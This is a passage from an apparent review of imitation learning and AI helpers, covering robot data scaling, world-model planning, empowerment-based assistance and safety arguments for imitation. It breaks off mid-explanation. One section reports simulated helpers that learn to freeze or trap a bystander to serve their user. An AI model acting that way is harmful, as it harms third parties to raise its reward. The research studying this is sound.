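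Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that one phone agent scored 76.7% on AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark, and 39.7% on the newer MobileWorld. Another fell from 63.7% to 12.8%. MobileWorld's tasks are longer and often involve several apps, so these drops reflect greater difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Published figures can be unreliable even on a single benchmark. *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports a rerun of an agent whose developer had published a score of 97.4% on AndroidWorld. In the rerun, the agent completed 83 of the 116 tasks, or 71.6%.

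### Thirty-two rooms

AndroidControl couldn't separate the number of demonstrations from the number of places they came from. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, designed a robot study to separate the two. In one task the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. People demonstrated both tasks with a hand-held gripper, which they could carry from room to room without the robot.

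The researchers collected three datasets for each task: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms with a different object in each. Each object or room had about 120 demonstrations. They trained separate policies by imitation on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or rooms, with varying fractions of the demonstrations, and tested every policy only on objects or in rooms it had not seen. Testers gave points for each stage of the task, and the researchers converted the points into a score between 0 and 1. To keep testers from favoring a policy, a program picked at random which one controlled the robot in each trial. The project took over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a real robot.

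The table gives the power laws that Lin and colleagues fitted to the gap between the robot's score and a perfect score of 1. The last column is the factor by which the number of objects or rooms has to grow to halve the gap.

| Task | What varied | β | α | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Objects | 0.825 | 0.703 | 2.7 times |
| Pouring | Rooms | 1.180 | 0.844 | 2.3 times |
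| Pouring | Rooms and objects together | 1.068 | 0.579 | 3.3 times |
| Mouse | Objects | 0.826 | 0.697 | 2.7 times |
| Mouse | Rooms | 0.827 | 0.466 | 4.4 times |
| Mouse | Rooms and objects together | 1.263 | 0.683 | 2.8 times |

When rooms and objects vary together in the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts a score of 0.8 at about 15 rooms, 0.9 at 41 and 0.95 at 114. Lin and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 rooms, each with its own object. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only six points. At 32 rooms, the curves predict scores of 0.86 for pouring and 0.88 for the mouse task, while the policies in the final tests scored 0.92 and 0.93.

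Adding demonstrations without adding rooms soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 rooms, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, which is 50 per room in each case. In another experiment, a pouring policy trained on one object in one room scored 0.14, and a policy trained on one object in each of 16 rooms scored 0.74. More rooms still helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the extra demonstrations don't explain this difference.

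A likely reason is that demonstrations in one room all share the same clues. A policy can find the coaster by its distance from the edge of the table, or recognise the mug by the light falling on it, and more demonstrations in that room will fit the same shortcuts. Demonstrations from a second room rule out many of these shortcuts at once. Extra objects also do this, but they help less when there are many rooms. Using four objects per room instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 when there was one room, but made no real difference when there were 16. The researchers therefore recommend visiting as many rooms as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each.

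They then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The next table shows how often the policies succeeded in eight new rooms with new objects.

| Task | Average success | Standard deviation between rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Placing the mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Folding towels | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
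| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

This is strong evidence that imitation can carry over to new environments with modest effort and without RL. If an afternoon covers 32 rooms, the same four people could cover the 1,191 rooms needed for a score of 0.99 in under 40 afternoons, provided they could find that many. But the standard deviations show that some rooms go badly despite the good average, so a helper that works well in most homes may still be useless in a particular one.

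The robot's skill came from its vision system as well as from the demonstrations. That system began as DINOv2, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images. When the researchers replaced it with an untrained network of the same size, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Each policy performed only one task, so the study measures how a skill carries over to new rooms, not how many skills a robot needs. The robot also didn't have to deal with people reacting to what it did.

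### Twenty thousand hours of people at work

Large robot models are meant to cover many tasks, which takes much more data than four people can collect in an afternoon. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn in homes, shops and workshops, covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. Software estimated each person's wrist and finger movements and converted them into commands for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The model learned to predict these commands from the video, so it had an action to learn from at every moment without hand labelling.

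Video of people doesn't teach a robot how its own arms and cameras behave. The researchers therefore then trained the model to imitate demonstrations from the robot itself, usually 100 for each of five tasks. These included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. As the amount of video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and showed no sign of levelling off. Every stage used supervised learning, so none of this improvement came from RL.

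If the remaining gap follows a power law between those two results, α is about 0.29, and each halving would take roughly 11 times as much video. That is a much slower rate than in the room study, though the tasks are also much harder. Zheng and colleagues fitted a different curve, for the model's error in predicting the movements of people in held-out videos:

$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D$$

The paper defines D as the number of hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case each doubling of the video lowers the error by about 0.002. Even then, the predicted error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the error has to start falling more slowly before that point.

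This prediction error closely tracked the robot's performance, which would let developers compare datasets without running thousands of trials on a real robot. Lin and colleagues had found that a similar error often didn't match how their robots performed. The agreement in *EgoScale* may be so close because its models differed only in how much video they were trained on. *EgoScale* also increased hours, scenes and tasks together, so its results can't show which mattered most.

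The researchers also reduced the labeled data needed for new tasks by adding a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had demonstrated. This stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. The robot could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding in 88% of trials. It unscrewed bottles in 55% of trials, with one robot demonstration per bottle. Without the middle stage, or without the large set of videos, it failed at both tasks. Neither task appeared in the middle stage, but similar movements did.

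In all these tests, the robot had at least one demonstration of the task on its own hardware, and the researchers matched the starting positions between trials. So the results show that video makes new tasks much easier to teach, but not how well the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) tested new scenes directly, but on a much smaller scale. They started from π0.5, a large robot model that Physical Intelligence released in 2025 and described as having "open-world generalization". They fine-tuned one copy on five hours of robot demonstrations and another on the same five hours plus five hours of recordings of people. The table shows success rates in per cent.

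| Task and scene | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Object in container, familiar | 70 | 60 |
| Object in container, new | 20 | 40 |
| Cup on saucer, familiar | 65 | 55 |
| Cup on saucer, new | 30 | 45 |

Doriwala and colleagues call the results conclusive, but the percentages suggest about 20 trials each, so 20% and 40% would be four and eight successes. The second copy also had twice as much data, and no copy was trained on ten hours of robot demonstrations for comparison. The researchers work for Scale, a company that sells training data. However, they cite a larger study from Physical Intelligence in which human recordings roughly doubled performance in several kinds of new situation, and helped more when the model had already seen more varied robot data.

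π0.5 was pretrained on broad data, but after fine-tuning on five hours of narrow data, its success rate fell by more than half when the scene changed. In one case the researchers traced poor results to a camera mount that someone had bumped slightly out of place. Broad pretraining may not keep a robot working well in new scenes if the fine-tuning demonstrations all look alike.

### Actions that nobody recorded

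Most video doesn't record the actions behind it. A recording of someone playing a game shows the screen but not which buttons they pressed. *EgoScale* could estimate actions because hands are visible and robot hands move in similar ways. In other cases, researchers often use an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that led from one to the other. To provide training examples for this model, the learner first acts in the environment and records its own actions. The model then labels the video with actions, and the learner trains on the labelled video with ordinary behaviour cloning.

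In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) point out that these labels are unreliable when two actions have the same result. In the door grid, a helper that walks into a wall ends up in the same cell as one that stays still, so no model can infer the action from the recording. The program still has to choose one action as the label, and the learner may then favour that action in situations where only the other works.

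UfO avoids labelling actions. One network proposes an action, and a second predicts the next state. The first network learns to propose actions whose predicted result matches the teacher's next state, while the second learns how the environment works from the learner's own attempts. If two actions lead to the same result, either one is acceptable. A short final stage trains the policy to produce whole trajectories that are hard to distinguish from the teacher's.

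Gavenski and colleagues report that UfO outperformed both its teacher and rival methods in five standard test environments, and they take its more consistent scores as a sign that it generalises better. This is weak evidence about new environments, because a policy can be very consistent in the environment where it practised. The method saves labels only where the learner can practise safely, and a household robot usually can't try thousands of unsuitable movements in someone's home.

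### Robots that collect their own data

A robot that already succeeds some of the time could in principle produce its own demonstrations. It would run its current policy, add the successful attempts to the human demonstrations and train again. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tested how much human work this saves.

The researchers wanted a robot to fold laundry, but had to simplify the task repeatedly. Clothes vary too much, so they switched to socks. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations folded about 30% of them, but the program that checked for success was wrong 10–20% of the time, even after people had labelled 700 attempts for it. If the robot succeeds in 30% of attempts and the checker misjudges 15% of both successes and failures, about 29% of the "successes" it adds to the training data are really failures.

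The researchers next had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook, a task where success is easy to detect. The robot's success rate fell over several hundred attempts, apparently because constant handling bent the mitt out of shape, and recovered after the mitt was left alone for a few hours. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once every hundred attempts, until the researchers tied a string to it. They finally settled on rigid objects, such as a roll of tape that the robot hangs on a hook.

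Even on these simpler tasks, the robot's own data improved performance by only around 10%, across seven tasks (two on real robots and five in simulation) and over 100 hours of autonomous collection. Collecting a few more human demonstrations was consistently a better use of the effort. One reason may be that a robot succeeds mostly in situations it can already handle, so its successes add little to its data. The room study suggests another reason, which is that a robot working all night on the same bench produces many more demonstrations but no new rooms.

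This result for robots is from 2024, and better policies and checkers may have changed it since then. Autonomous practice is already much easier for software, because a program can reset a simulated app instantly and read its exact state. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,570 recordings of people using 50 phone apps into simulated copies of the apps. After an agent practised in 40 of these copies by RL, its success rate on 100 tasks on real phones rose by 16.3 points, though all these tasks came from apps it had practised in.

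The recordings helped here as evidence of how the apps behave, much as recordings of Minecraft players were most useful as a model of the builder. In one real app, tapping "disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen, but in a copy the researchers made with an earlier method, the same tap turned the setting off at once. An agent that practised in that copy would learn to stop one tap too soon. Wang and colleagues replayed every human recording in their copies to catch such errors. With this check, 94.0% of the improvement in simulation carried over to real phones, compared with 54.7% when the program checked the copies only against its own understanding of the app.

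### Copying or planning

A system can learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and use it to plan instead of copying an expert. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, July 2026) compared the two approaches in theory and on robots. In the theory, a learner faces a set C of tasks in a world whose rules never change. Only the reward differs between tasks, as when one partner wants the apple and another the pear. The imitator sees K expert episodes, divided among the tasks, while the planner gets K episodes of its own exploration and no demonstrations.

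They prove that the planner can bring the reward it loses on every task down to order $K^{-1/2}$, leaving out factors that don't involve the number of tasks. For any imitator, however, there is some set of tasks on which the average loss is at least of order

$$\min\left\{H,\;\frac{H\,|S|\,|C|}{K}\right\}$$

where H is the number of steps and |S| the number of states. With 10,000 episodes and 100 tasks, the imitator has only about 100 demonstrations of each task, and in the worst case the others tell it nothing about what to do. The planner can use all 10,000 episodes for every task, because each one contains information about the same world.

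Planning doesn't always need fewer demonstrations, because as K grows, the imitator's bound falls in proportion to 1/K, faster than the planner's, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Zhang and colleagues note that, for a target error ε, planning needs fewer only when the number of tasks exceeds roughly $H^4|S||A|/\varepsilon$, where |A| is the number of actions. In the door grid, with 870 states, 5 actions, 25 steps and a target error of 1, this is about 1.7 billion tasks. The formula leaves out constants and describes worst cases, so in practice planning may have the advantage with far fewer tasks, but the theorem alone is no reason to prefer it for a small number of tasks.

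The planner also has to know what counts as success on each new task. If it must learn every reward separately, it has the same disadvantage as the imitator. A helper has this problem whenever only its partner knows the goal.

A second theorem covers a learner that can generalise between tasks using their known features. In the example behind it, the best action switches back and forth many times as the task varies smoothly. A policy that scores actions with too simple a formula can't represent all these switches, however many demonstrations it is trained on. The planner avoids this problem because it learns the simpler facts about the world and computes the best action when needed. A large neural network could represent a far more complicated rule, so this limit applies to particular kinds of imitator, not to imitation in general.

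In the experiments, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) proposes a movement, and a world model generates a video of what would probably happen. The vision-language model then corrects the plan and compares several nearby alternatives before the robot moves. The table gives success rates in per cent. The second row gives the results for the same system without the world model.

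| System | Two tasks in a row | New layout | New task | New task, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Planner without world model | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |

When the objects moved, π0.5 often reached for the place where the target had been in training. The full planner succeeded in 82.0% of these trials, although its grasping policy had learned from just 5 demonstrations per task, compared with more than 40 for π0.5. Nearly half of its lead over π0.5 came from the vision-language model and the division of the task into separate movements, since the planner reached 37.7% without a world model. The full planner is slow because it has to generate videos before it acts.

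The comparison put imitation at a disadvantage. In the layout test, π0.5 had learned each task from a single arrangement of objects, and Lin and colleagues had already shown that a policy can perform badly after training in one place. In the new-task tests, π0.5 learned from the vision-language model's exploratory attempts. On the real robot, all ten of these attempts failed, so they were useful for learning how objects move but contained no success to copy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an imitator that had seen the same tasks in dozens of layouts, so their experiments don't show whether varied demonstrations would have closed the gap.

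## Helpers trained without action labels

A helper, like *World Action Planner*, needs to know what counts as success, but often only its partner knows the goal. Some researchers reward the helper for something that tends to benefit the partner whatever the goal is, such as giving the partner more places to go. Others train the helper to infer the goal from what the partner does. Neither approach needs anyone to label the right action at each step, but both have other requirements, usually including a simulator and a partner to practise with.

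### Counting where the partner can go

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer and colleagues reward the helper for giving its partner more choice. A partner that can reach more states is more likely to be able to reach the one it wants. Let $p_n(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that a partner now in state s will be in state s′ after n steps, and let π be the partner's policy. The paper has three measures of choice:

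$$\text{Discrete choice}=\big|\{s':p_n(s'\mid s)>0\}\big|$$

$$\text{Entropic choice}=-\sum_{s'}p_n(s'\mid s)\log p_n(s'\mid s)$$

$$\text{Immediate choice}=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Discrete choice is the number of states the partner could be in after n steps. Entropic choice also depends on how evenly the probability is spread over those states, so a state the partner almost never reaches adds little. Immediate choice is the entropy of the partner's next action, or how unpredictable that action is. If the environment is deterministic and each action leads to a different state, immediate choice equals entropic choice one step ahead. Immediate choice also takes much less compute, because the program doesn't have to simulate the future. The helper learns by RL to raise one of these measures over the episode, with a discount factor that sets how much later steps count.

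A small example is a corridor of six cells with a door in cell 4. The partner stands in cell 3 and moves left, moves right or stays still with equal probability. If it walks into the closed door, it stays where it is. The table gives the three measures for this example, with the first two calculated over the next two steps.

| Measure | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | 3 cells | 5 cells |
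| Entropic choice | 1.35 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Immediate choice | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

With either of the first two measures, the helper gets more reward when the door is open, so it can learn to stand on the switch without being told about the apple. Immediate choice stays the same because this partner tries to walk right as often when the door is closed as when it is open. Immediate choice is useful only if the partner's behaviour reflects its real options.

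Moving the switch in the original door grid made the old action labels wrong, but the first two measures still reward the right thing. They are less reliable when there are two doors and the helper can open only one at a time. Discrete choice favours the door with more cells behind it, whether the partner wants the apple or the pear. Looking only a few steps ahead can help. If the partner is waiting beside the apple's door, opening that door adds cells the partner can reach in two steps, while opening the pear's door on the far side of the room adds none.

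### Dead ends and a game of tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the idea in small grids, with a partner that had already learned to go for the apple. In the door grid, the helper learned to hold the door open. In another grid, the partner had to enter a dead end to reach its goal. A helper that looked far enough ahead let the partner through, but a short-sighted one blocked its way.

This failure follows from how many cells the partner can reach. In open space, it can reach 13 cells in two steps, counting the one it stands in. In the middle of a passage one cell wide it can reach 5, and at the closed end only 3. A helper that looks two steps ahead therefore loses reward when its partner enters the passage. With a long horizon, the cells outside still count while the partner is inside, because the partner has time to walk back out, so blocking the passage only takes cells away. An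 engineer who doesn't know the partner's goal still has to choose the horizon, and a bad choice can make the helper get in its partner's way.

The larger experiments used immediate choice. In a foraging game, the partner can pick some of the apples only when the helper is beside it. Helpers trained on choice did about as well as helpers trained for cooperation. In tag, the helper has to protect its partner from pursuers in a continuous space. The table shows the average number of times the pursuers caught the partner per episode. The "cage" variants were meant to keep the helper close to the partner.

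| Help given | Times caught |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Random movement | 7.12 |
| Cage | 6.80 |
| "Supervised" | 6.94 |
| "Supervised" with cage | 6.80 |
| Trained on choice | 2.87 |

Training on choice reduced the number of catches by 62%, compared with 8% for the "supervised" baseline. That baseline learned by RL from the partner's own reward, so the result shows that choice was a better reward for this game, but not how an imitator would have done. Choice probably worked better because the partner's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, while its freedom to move changes all the time, which gives the helper much more to learn from.

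The foraging and tag experiments also rely on direct access to the partner's policy, because calculating immediate choice requires the probability of every action the partner might take. A simulated partner's network outputs these probabilities, but for a human partner, engineers would have to estimate them from recordings of what people do, usually by behaviour cloning.

High entropy isn't always good for the partner, either. A partner that knows its goal and walks straight to it has an immediate choice close to zero, while one that dithers scores highly. This probably does little harm in tag, where a cornered player has few sensible moves and a safe one has many. It is more of a problem when the partner is a person carrying out a plan, because the measure would penalise the helper for that person's certainty.

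### Influence on the future

Empowerment is an older measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. In its original form it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state:

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A)$$

where H stands for entropy here. In the corridor, the partner's next move has an empowerment of 1.58 bits when the door is open, if it picks among its three moves with equal probability. When the door is closed, moving right and staying still have the same result, and the figure drops to 0.92. Over two steps the values are 2.20 and 1.35, the same as for entropic choice. This is because nothing in the corridor is random, so the partner's moves fully determine where it ends up and the second term is zero.

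The two measures differ when chance or other agents move the partner. For example, if the floor carries it to a random cell, the partner has high entropic choice but zero empowerment. A helper trained on entropic choice could in principle earn reward by pushing its partner around unpredictably, but one trained on empowerment could not.

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train helpers in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). They estimated it by simulating random futures from the current state and measuring the variance of the final states. Variance is a rough substitute because it can be lower when the partner can reach more positions. If a partner is equally likely to end up at −5 or +5 on a line, the variance of its final position is 25. If it is equally likely to end up at any of the eleven integers from −5 to +5, the variance is only 10.

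Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random futures with learned predictions. Their method, ESR, aims at effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions the partner actually takes instead of the most influence it could have. One network learns which future states tend to follow when it sees the partner's current action, and another learns the same without seeing the action. The helper's reward is, up to a constant, an estimate of

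$$\log\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a^{\text{partner}})}{p(s^+\mid s)}$$

where $s^+$ is a later state. If the partner's action made that state twice as likely as it was on average, the helper earns one bit. The networks learn from experience that the helper and partner generate together, so the method needs neither a reward from the partner nor a list of goals.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what the partner wants. With $\mathcal{E}$ for effective empowerment and $\mathcal{J}$ for the partner's expected reward averaged over possible goals, they show that

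$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where β describes how reliably the partner picks better actions over worse ones. Raising empowerment therefore raises the least reward the partner can expect on average. The proof assumes that the method looks far enough ahead, that the partner can eventually reach every state, and that its possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are rarely spread like this, and the theorem gives no guarantee to a particular partner who wants one particular thing. They give the example of a family that has a child and so has fewer options for holidays. A helper that only tried to keep the family's options open would be working against its wishes.

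### Empowerment in the kitchen

Myers and colleagues compared ESR with Du and colleagues' method in a grid where the helper moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, both did about equally well in the end, although ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better than the older method, which did worse than a helper that acted at random.

The next test was Overcooked, where the helper saw the kitchen as images and its partner was a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The table gives the average rewards. "Reward inference" is a method that estimates the partner's reward.

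| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR did best in all three, beating the random helper by 21%, 40% and 32%. These gains are useful, but judging by the random helper's scores, much of the total came from the partner. Even ESR scored only 8.40 in the coordination ring, which is less than one soup every two games if a soup is worth 20, as in the original game.

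In one game, the ESR helper waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it. A second pot was nearly full, and finishing that soup might have earned a reward sooner, but following the partner gave the partner's action more effect. Whether this is good help depends on why the partner chose the empty pot. If it had overlooked the nearly full one, a helper that pointed out that pot would have been more useful.

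No one labelled the helper's actions in this experiment, but the training still depended on recordings of people cooking, because the helper practised with a partner trained to imitate them. ESR also requires data on the partner's actions, and it learns by trial and error, which would be slow and sometimes unpleasant for a real cook. Myers and colleagues did not test it with people.

### Writing the predictable part of a program

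A coding assistant often starts with a useful suggestion, then keeps writing and makes decisions that the programmer wanted to make. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies empowerment to this problem. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write only predictable text and to stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

It needs a collection of finished programs and no simulator. The training program cuts each finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows the cut, and the method picks the longest stretch for which

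$$-\log_2\hat p(\text{stretch}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

The assistant learns to write this stretch and then stop. If η is 0.32, the whole stretch must have a probability above 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.84 and the fourth lowers it to 0.25, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The model that estimates these probabilities isn't given the problem the program is meant to solve, so it finds text that is predictable without knowing the goal.

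Entropy is linked to empowerment because the entropy of the programmer's next token is an upper bound on that token's influence on the rest of the program. A token that is easy to predict has low entropy, so the programmer gives up little control by letting the assistant write it. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of the entropy rough, because it uses a single sample and a language model in place of the real programmer.

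Empower trains the assistant with SFT, although nobody labels good help. The assistant copies text from a finished program, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' pretrained Minecraft assistant copied builders. The method changes only how much text the assistant copies before stopping, which makes the comparison with ordinary SFT unusually clean. One baseline copied the next 10 tokens, another the next 20, and a third a random number between 1 and 30. On 554 competition problems, with a language model playing the programmer, Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline, almost tripling it. This experiment is also evidence that imitation works much better when engineers choose the right part of a recording to imitate.

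The main test may overstate this result because Gemma-3-27B both wrote the solutions to all 4,138 training problems and simulated the programmer, so the assistant had been trained to predict the same model it was tested with. Empower also did better in a second test with a Llama model as the programmer, which makes this overlap less likely to explain the whole gain.

Eighteen people then solved a programming problem with two assistants in random order. The baseline this time was the original model, with no SFT on programs and with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens.

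| Measure | Empower | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). 61% also rated its suggestions as more relevant, but with so few people this could easily be chance. Judging by the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the baseline, so the improvement was mostly fewer interruptions and less text to undo. For this study the researchers used a much looser threshold (η = 4) than in the simulation. This lets a stretch of text continue until its probability falls to 1 in 16, so people may have wanted longer suggestions than the simulated programmer did.

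### Room for one partner, less for others

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this in randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with a user, a helper and a bystander whom the helper isn't meant to serve. The helper moves boxes that block people's way. One version of the helper learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer and serve the user's goal. The table gives the percentage of grids in which the bystander had less empowerment than with a helper that moved at random. Each entry comes from 100 grids.

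| What the helper can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the methods is small enough to be due to chance. In the other rows, the difference is large, and empowerment does less damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring helper treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment helper gains little by freezing them.

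Some helpers harmed the bystander by staying on the bystander's goal, and others by leaving the bystander trapped in a corner where the user had no reason to go. In 106 grids, the original helper had reduced the bystander's empowerment. Adding that empowerment to the helper's reward, with equal weight, increased it in 52% of these grids and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then earned significantly less reward. Someone also has to choose the weights, because the mathematics doesn't determine how much a bystander should count.

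### Inferring the goal

In an assistance game, only the partner knows the shared reward at first, so the helper treats the partner's actions as evidence. If θ is a possible goal and a an action the partner takes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid a,s)\propto P(a\mid s,\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose the helper in the door grid initially assigns equal probability to the apple and the pear being the partner's goal. It expects the partner to step towards the apple's door 90% of the time if the goal is the apple, and 20% of the time if it is the pear. After one step towards that door, the probability of the apple is 82%, and after two it is 95%. The helper can then choose the action with the highest expected reward, or it can wait or ask if that is worth more than acting now. Unlike a helper that maximises choice, it can prefer the smaller of two rooms because the partner wants to go there.

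To do this, the helper needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people with each goal behave. If the model is wrong, the helper can become confident in the wrong goal. For example, a partner who steps towards the apple's door only to get round an obstacle would mislead the helper above. Empowerment requires neither the list nor the model. Ellis and colleagues describe it as a special case of the assistance game in which empowerment stands in for the unknown reward.

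*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* trains a helper to infer its partner's goal without writing the inference out as a formula. Two agents collect objects on a grid, and only one class of object, such as lemons, is worth anything. The simulated partner knows which class, while the helper has to find out by watching. Both learn by RL from their joint reward, but neither sees any reward until the episode is over, so the helper can't discover the right class by picking things up and checking the reward.

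The table gives the joint reward in two versions of the task. In the second, every move the partner makes carries a penalty of 0.4, so the pair earns more reward when the partner leaves the work to the helper.

| Team | Free movement | Partner pays to move |
|---|---|---|
| Partner alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| With a helper that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| With the trained helper | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| With a helper that is told the class | 4.9 | 4.0 |

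When movement was penalized, the trained helper provided about 86% of the benefit of a helper that was told the goal. Its partner moved just enough to show the goal and left most of the collecting to the helper. In a later experiment, people took the simulated partner's place and scored significantly higher with the helper than alone. This is encouraging evidence that a helper can learn to infer people's goals by practising with a program, though the people only had to communicate one of two classes. AssistanceZero extended goal inference to far more possible goals, but it practised with a model of the builder based partly on imitation.

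### The bill for a new environment

These methods replace labels on the helper's actions with other resources. Some of those resources carry over to a new environment, but engineers have to supply others again.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed again in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice maximisation | A place to practise; a partner; for immediate choice, the partner's action probabilities | The place, and a partner who can act in it |
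| Empowerment from random futures | A simulator that can start from the current state | The simulator |
| ESR | A place to practise; a partner whose actions the helper sees | Both |
| Empower | Text to copy; a model that judges what is predictable | New text, and perhaps a new model, if people write differently there |
| Joint training with a simulated partner | A simulator; a set of tasks; a reward for training | The simulator and reward, and new tasks if the goals change |
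| AssistanceZero | A simulator; possible goals; a model of the human partner | The simulator, any new goals, and a partner model that fits |

The definition of choice or empowerment applies unchanged in a new environment, but the policy the helper learned from this reward may not work there. A helper that has practised with the switch in only one place can learn to walk right, as an imitator can, and will then have to practise again when the switch moves.

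The partner can be the hardest item to replace. Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks sometimes got stuck even in the kitchens where their training data was recorded. A clone from one kitchen may be a poor stand-in for a person in another, so a developer training a helper for a new kitchen may have to record people there first. These recordings are easier to get than demonstrations of good help because people only have to do what they normally do, and no expert helper is needed.

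Simulators can require recordings too. The simulated phone apps in *Trace2World* took about 31 each. A project that already has a simulator, such as a game or a warehouse with a detailed computer model, doesn't need these recordings and can vary the layout freely. For a household robot, recording thirty demonstrations in each new home might well take less work than building a simulator accurate enough to practise in.

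## Safety arguments for and against imitation

In the grids that Yang and colleagues studied, a helper could freeze a bystander to serve its user better, and its reward did not penalize this. A helper trained to imitate a considerate person would be unlikely to do so, because it is not trained to maximize a reward and the recordings it learns from contain no such behavior. Some researchers therefore think the safety of imitation justifies accepting its limits.

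In *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to list them, though he argues that the idea is seriously flawed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply similar reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had that control. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Imitation training pushes a system towards being hard to tell from a person, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) pushes it towards being as competent as possible.

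This argument concerns catastrophes and offers little reassurance about ordinary harm, since an AI that imitates a careless carer will also be careless. History supports the argument's claim that nobody has taken over the world, but its claim about what a person would do after succeeding is weaker, because no recording shows this.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

The safety case for imitation depends on the copy being good enough, including while it is still learning. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the strongest formal version of this case. Earlier theory assumed that the learner could restart the task after a failure, but a sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship. The paper's learner gets no restarts and queries the expert before acting, whereas DAgger queries the expert about mistakes the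 learner has already made.

The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the expert and a weight for each, which is the probability that this model is the true one. Whenever the expert acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps the n-th one only if

$$w(\pi_n)\ge\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m)$$

where α is a small number that the engineer chooses. For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the expert to choose the action with the probability left over:

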